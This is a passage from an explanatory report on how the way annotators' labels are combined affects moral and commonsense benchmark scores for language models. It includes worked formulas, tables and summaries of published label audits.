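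VariErr, one of the datasets in the 2025 competition, used a similar method. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote an explanation for each label. All four then judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations was valid, including their own. A label that even its own annotator no longer defends was probably a mistake, while one that others accept as reasonable probably reflects a real difference. The same method would suit moral scenarios. If A explains that the nurse told the truth, everyone can see that A misread the text. If A explains that kindness mattered more, B can disagree and still accept the reason as valid. The extra round takes a lot of work, adding 7,732 judgements for only 500 items.

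Even projects that keep every vote often decide in advance whose votes to collect. For the pairs of actions, Lourie and colleagues screened workers for reliability with MACE, which may have excluded some people with unusual moral views as well as careless workers.

### What it costs

Estimating the vote share on a single scenario to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, can take about 96 people. For 1,000 scenarios, that comes to 96,000 labels, compared with the 2,320 that tie-breaking needed in the earlier example.

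Few projects need that much precision. When a project compares models over a whole dataset, errors on individual scenarios largely average out, at least with cross-entropy. A project can also collect many votes on a random sample of scenarios and few on the rest. Storing votes that annotators have already given costs almost nothing.

A project can therefore publish a single label for users who want one and the votes for everyone else. Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss4Arg*, did this for political arguments from Swiss voting brochures. Twelve annotators, three for each national language, classified 2,881 passages as claims, supporting premises or neither. The majority vote determined the final label, and an adjudicator settled ties. The team released the final labels together with each annotator's labels.

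All twelve annotators agreed on only 29% of the passages, a figure that can't be worked out from the final labels. The individual labels also showed that one Italian annotator disagreed with nearly everyone, including the other two Italians, and labelled far more passages as "claims". Users of the dataset can decide whether to exclude that person's labels.

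## How the labelling procedure changes benchmark scores

When a benchmark scores models against a single stored label for each scenario, wrong labels cause some answers to be scored incorrectly. The effect on a model's overall score depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the model makes the same mistakes as the annotators.

### Scores against imperfect labels

Suppose every scenario has a correct answer and two possible labels. Let *a* be a model's true accuracy and *e* the share of final labels that are wrong. The model's answer matches the stored label when both are right. It also matches when both are wrong, because with two labels there is only one wrong answer to give. If the model's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels:

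measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Suppose Model X is truly right 95% of the time and Model Y 90% of the time. If single annotators who are right 80% of the time label the scenarios, the label error rate *e* is 0.20. Model X then scores 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77%, and Model Y scores 74%.

The formula can also be written as *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*), so label errors multiply the difference between any two models' scores by 1 − 2*e*, which shrinks the true gap of five points to three. The next table applies the formula to other procedures, using error rates from the earlier examples with the same annotators.

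| How the project sets the label | Wrong labels | Model X | Model Y | Gap in points | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 20.0% | 77.0% | 74.0% | 3.0 | 80.0% |
| Third vote on conflicts | 10.4% | 85.6% | 81.7% | 4.0 | 89.6% |
| Third vote, but annotators judge alike on half the scenarios | 15.2% | 81.3% | 77.8% | 3.5 | 84.8% |
| Expert who is right 95% of the time settles conflicts | 5.6% | 90.0% | 85.5% | 4.4 | 94.4% |
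| Project drops all conflicts | 5.9% | 89.7% | 85.3% | 4.4 | 94.1% |

Model X scores 13 points higher in the fourth row than in the first, although the model itself is unchanged. Scores from benchmarks with different labelling procedures are therefore hard to compare. For example, Model X with third-vote labels (85.6%) looks no better than Model Y with expert labels (85.5%).

In principle, a project could correct a score for wrong labels by calculating the true accuracy, *a* = (score − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*), where *e* is the share of labels that are wrong. But this needs a good estimate of *e*. If we know only that *e* is between 8% and 12%, a score of 85.6% could mean a true accuracy of anything from 92% to 97%.

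### The ceiling

With third-vote labels, even a perfect model scores only 89.6%, because it loses a point on every scenario with a wrong label. This hardly matters for a weak model, whose own mistakes account for most of its lost points. For a strong model it matters a great deal:

| True accuracy | Score | Points lost per 1,000 scenarios | Lost because the label is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.9% | 421 | 62 (15%) |
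| 90% | 81.7% | 183 | 94 (51%) |
| 95% | 85.6% | 144 | 99 (69%) |
| 99% | 88.8% | 112 | 103 (92%) |

A developer who studied the 99% model's "errors" would mostly find mistakes by annotators. Training the model to match the mistaken labels would make its judgement worse.

A score above the ceiling is a warning sign. If 10.4% of the labels are wrong, a model that scores 97% must have matched at least 74 of the 104 wrong labels in every 1,000. The model may have seen the labels during training, or it may tend to make the same mistakes as the annotators.

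### When a model shares the annotators' mistakes

The formula assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the annotators', which is unlikely in practice. In the nurse scenario, a model and a tired annotator might both overlook the words "though he did". If the annotators overlooked them, a model that does the same gains a point, and a model that reads the sentence properly may lose one.

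A more general formula allows for this. Let *m* be the share of scenarios that the model gets wrong, and *s* the share on which the model and the label are both wrong:

measured accuracy = 1 − *e* − *m* + 2*s*

Each shared mistake is worth two points, because it turns what would have been a lost point elsewhere into a match on a scenario where a correct answer would have lost. Here are Models X and Y again, on 1,000 scenarios of which 104 have wrong labels:

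| Model | Its own mistakes | Mistakes shared with the labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 5 | 85.6% |
| Y, mistakes independent of the labels | 100 | 10 | 81.6% |
| Y, many shared mistakes | 100 | 40 | 87.6% |

In the last row, Model Y scores higher than Model X despite making twice as many mistakes. In general, the worse model scores higher when the difference in how many mistakes the two models share with the labels is more than half the difference in their total mistakes. Model Y makes 50 more mistakes than Model X, so it scores higher only if it shares at least 26 more mistakes with the labels than Model X does.

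In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) audited SocialIQa, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people's motives and reactions. Two researchers, supervised by a senior colleague, reviewed all 1,954 questions in its development set and judged 576 (29.5%) to be flawed. Most were ambiguous or inconsistent, and others had implausible answers, duplicated options or broken grammar.

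On the full set, GPT-4 scored 81% and OpenAI's o1 scored 80%. On the 1,378 questions that passed the review, GPT-4 scored 90% and o1 scored 92%. These rounded figures imply that GPT-4 matched the stored answer on about 59% of the flawed questions and o1 on about 51%. We would expect this pattern if bad labels lowered the better model's score more.

The evidence is weak, though. The gaps are only one or two points, and both models are now old. Mousavi and colleagues dropped the flawed questions instead of relabelling them, so nobody knows which model answered those better. The reviewers also used models' answers to help find problems, and this could have influenced which questions they rejected.

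Reward models score other models' answers during training, and their benchmarks provide a clearer case. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks by comparing the answers of 114 models. Their method estimates each model's general ability, then checks whether more able models match each item's stored label more or less often. If they match it less often, the label is probably wrong.

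One high-scoring reward model matched 78% of the labels that the researchers had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models, so part of its high score came from repeating errors. Land and Bikel suggest that the benchmark's material may have been in the model's very large training set, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. The model's answers alone don't show which explanation is correct.

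The same method would be risky for moral scenarios. It takes a different answer from strong models as evidence against a label, and Land and Bikel also used a language model's judgements to check the results. That is reasonable for finding a wrong answer to a sum, but Russo and colleagues found that models often gave nearly unanimous answers to dilemmas that divided people. If strong models all rated the nurse's lie acceptable and most people did not, the method could flag the people's label as a mistake.

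Label errors can also lean in one direction, which favours one kind of model. In an earlier example, a second annotator checked only the scenarios that the first had marked "wrong". Of the 500 scenarios that really were wrong, 180 ended up labelled "not wrong", while 20 of the 500 that were not wrong were labelled "wrong".

Two models that are each right 90% of the time can get different scores. Suppose a strict model errs only by condemning acceptable actions, and a lenient one errs only by excusing wrong ones. If their mistakes are otherwise unrelated to the labels, the strict model scores 70.8% and the lenient one 77.2%. The checking rule alone produces this 6.4-point gap, without any shared misreadings or leaked answers.

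Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, work out when label errors reverse the expected ranking of two models. Only the scenarios on which the models disagree affect their order. The ranking can reverse only if the labels are less reliable on scenarios that only the better model gets right than on scenarios that only the worse model gets right.

Suppose two models disagree on 155 scenarios. The better model is right on 100 difficult ones, which annotators label with 70% accuracy, and the worse model is right on the other 55, which they label with 90% accuracy. With single labels, the better model gains a net 40 points on the first group and loses a net 44 on the second, so it finishes four points behind. A third vote raises label accuracy to 78.4% and 97.2%. The better model then gains about 57 points and loses about 52, so it finishes ahead.

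If annotators were right only 40% of the time on the first group, however, a third vote would push the better model further behind.

### Better labels or more scenarios?

A third vote makes scores more accurate, but it may not be the best way to identify the better model. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label each for many items is more likely to identify the better of two models than taking majority votes on fewer items. Single labels shrink the measured gap between the models, but the extra items more than compensate by reducing the effect of chance.

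Their proof covers projects that collect the same number of votes on every item. They mention collecting two labels and adding a third only when the first two disagree, but do not analyse it. A rough calculation suggests that single labels are better in that case too. With annotators who are right 80% of the time, tie-breaking widens the measured gap by a factor of 1.32 (from 0.6 to 0.792 of the true gap), but it takes 2.32 labels per scenario on average. With one label per scenario, the same number of labels would cover 2.32 times as many scenarios, which improves precision by a factor of √2.32, or 1.52.

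If two models have true accuracies of 95% and 94%, a benchmark built with 2,320 labels would rank the better one higher about 81% of the time with single labels and 78% of the time with third votes. This assumes that models and annotators make their mistakes independently. By the same calculation, single labels work better for comparing closely matched models whenever annotators are better than chance.

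There are good reasons not to apply this result directly to moral benchmarks. Dorner and Hardt make exceptions for projects that want to know a model's exact accuracy, that spend a significant amount on new items, or whose label errors favour the worse model. Good moral scenarios take work to write, and a developer may care more about whether a model is right 95% of the time than whether it beats a rival. The proof also defines the correct label as the majority view of everyone who might have been asked, so it doesn't apply to scenarios where the majority view isn't the standard.

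Even for projects that then collect single labels, Dorner and Hardt recommend a small pilot with several labels per item.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) studied how to divide a labelling budget between more items and more people per item. For every dataset tested, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to account for human disagreement on at least one scoring measure. The smallest sufficient totals almost always used more than ten people per item, and measures that depend on the full spread of votes benefited most from larger panels. So a project that ranks models by accuracy can label many items with few votes each, while one that asks models to predict how people divide should collect more votes on fewer items. Two or three votes per scenario do not suit either purpose especially well.

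### An audit of ETHICS

All these calculations assume that a scenario has an answer to get right. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, checked this for ETHICS, the dataset that kept only scenarios on which enough crowdworkers agreed. The two researchers, both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 random items from each of the three parts based on moral theories: utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They found these problems:

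| Problem | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers disagreed with the stored label | 19% | no figure given |
| The item needs more context to answer correctly | 17% | 8% |
| Knowing what is physically impossible is enough to answer | no figure given | 18% |

If the 19% were all label errors, a perfect model would score 81% on the utilitarian part, and differences between models would shrink by more than a third. It is doubtful that they all are, because the labels record which of two situations is more pleasant, and a philosopher has no special authority on that. The audit also doesn't report how often the two researchers agreed with each other, so we can't tell how many of these disagreements another pair of philosophers would share. With a sample of 100, sampling error alone gives the 19% figure a range of roughly 12% to 28%.

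The philosophers' training matters more when they criticize the questions. They point out that utilitarianism isn't only about pleasantness, and that the theories can all accommodate rules, character and consequences. A model could therefore choose the more pleasant situation every time without showing that it understands utilitarianism. Correct labels wouldn't fix this, because the problem is with what the score is supposed to measure.

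A vote also cannot supply missing context. Suppose a scenario says only that someone took money from a friend's wallet. Some annotators will imagine a theft and others a loan, and the majority label will reflect the more common guess. In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) edited scenarios from the Moral Stories dataset so that the right label changed, sometimes by altering only three to five words. A model that had scored 99.8% scored as low as 51% after the edits. Since a few words can change the right label, a scenario that omits such details may not have a right label.

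Items that can be answered without moral judgement are harder to catch, because annotators usually agree about them. For example, if someone in an item refused to water a neighbour's plants because the plants had flown to Paris, all five workers would reject the excuse and the item would easily pass the agreement rule. If 18% of items were like this, a model that rejected impossible excuses but guessed on everything else would score 59% on plain accuracy instead of 50%. Filtering by agreement may raise the share of such items, since it removes harder ones.

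Later datasets can also inherit faulty items from earlier ones. *Reasoning for Social Audio-Visual Question Answering* (2026) examines a benchmark that reuses questions from an older dataset, Social-IQ 2.0, about social situations in videos. Almost 6% of the reused questions were broken. Some had a stored answer that made no sense, such as "I do not speak Spanish", and others offered two nearly identical options, only one of which counted as correct. Land and Bikel also found errors in their benchmarks that later datasets had copied unchanged from earlier ones.

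### How noisy labels moved scores on commonsense questions

A noise audit published in 2024 measured how much a benchmark score can change when annotators disagree. It covered everyday common sense, such as whether "He drinks apple" is plausible, so its results can't be applied directly to moral judgement.

In one setting, six annotators from the organisations running the study each answered about 2,400 questions on four subjects, including camping and dental cleaning. In the other, 244 crowdworkers judged 2,000 sentences from an existing benchmark, five to each sentence.

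The audit used ideas from *Noise*, a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors, to separate different kinds of variation:

- Level noise is the difference between people's average answers. In a moral dataset, it would arise if one annotator condemned more actions overall than another.
- Pattern noise is disagreement about particular items. It would arise if two equally strict annotators condemned different actions.
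- System noise is the total variation, including a remainder that the other two don't explain.

Pattern noise was much larger than level noise in both settings. If moral labels behave the same way, replacing unusually strict or lenient annotators would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

The researchers then treated each person as if they were a model, and scored them against the most common answer of the others. They report that noise could change these estimates of human performance by almost 10 points in some cases, and ChatGPT's by more than 4. The ChatGPT result is now historical, but the way it came about is still useful. The researchers scored its answers against two sets of labels, the benchmark's original ones and the majority votes of the five new annotators:

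| How the five new annotators divided | Original labels | New majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 95% | 95% |
| One dissented | 86% | 90% |
| Two dissented | 76% | 70% |

The shifts of four and six points go in opposite directions, and both are uncertain because each row covers 100 sentences. Weighting the rows by how common each kind of sentence was gives an overall score of about 90% with either set of labels. The overall score therefore doesn't show that the choice of labels mattered on the sentences that divided people. A moral benchmark with more divided scenarios could show a larger overall change, especially if the shifts went in the same direction.

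### Scoring the same models under different rules

To measure the effect of tie-breaking directly, researchers would resolve the labelling conflicts in one set of moral scenarios by several methods, then score the same models against each resulting set of labels. A brief search found no such study, and no audit of a specifically moral benchmark from 2025 or 2026.

*SCRum-9* (2025), a multilingual dataset about people's attitudes to rumours on social media, comes close to testing how the labelling procedure changes scores. It provides labels combined in several ways, including by majority vote and by votes weighted by the annotators' confidence. It scores models against the majority of the annotators' first choices, and again against a target that also accepts the majority of their second choices when a model misses the first, to allow for more than one reasonable answer. A model's accuracy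 cannot fall under the second target, but it may rise more for some models than for others.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) consider a similar problem with language models that rate other models' answers. Researchers usually test such a judge by merging several human ratings into one label and counting how often the judge matches it. But people may consider more than one rating correct, so a judge can lose points for a rating that the human raters would have accepted.

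The closest example among moral datasets is *TenetBench*, where changing the rule for combining ratings shifted the overall violation rate by several points. This doesn't show whether a different rule would change the models' ranking.

Researchers who have kept the individual votes could test how the labelling procedure affects model rankings without collecting new labels. They could score the models' existing answers against the first annotator's labels, the third-vote labels and any expert decisions, and then on only the scenarios where the first two annotators agreed. If the same model led every time, the choice of procedure would matter little for the ranking. If the lead changed, they could check whether the models had made mistakes on the scenarios responsible or had taken different sides on a contested question.
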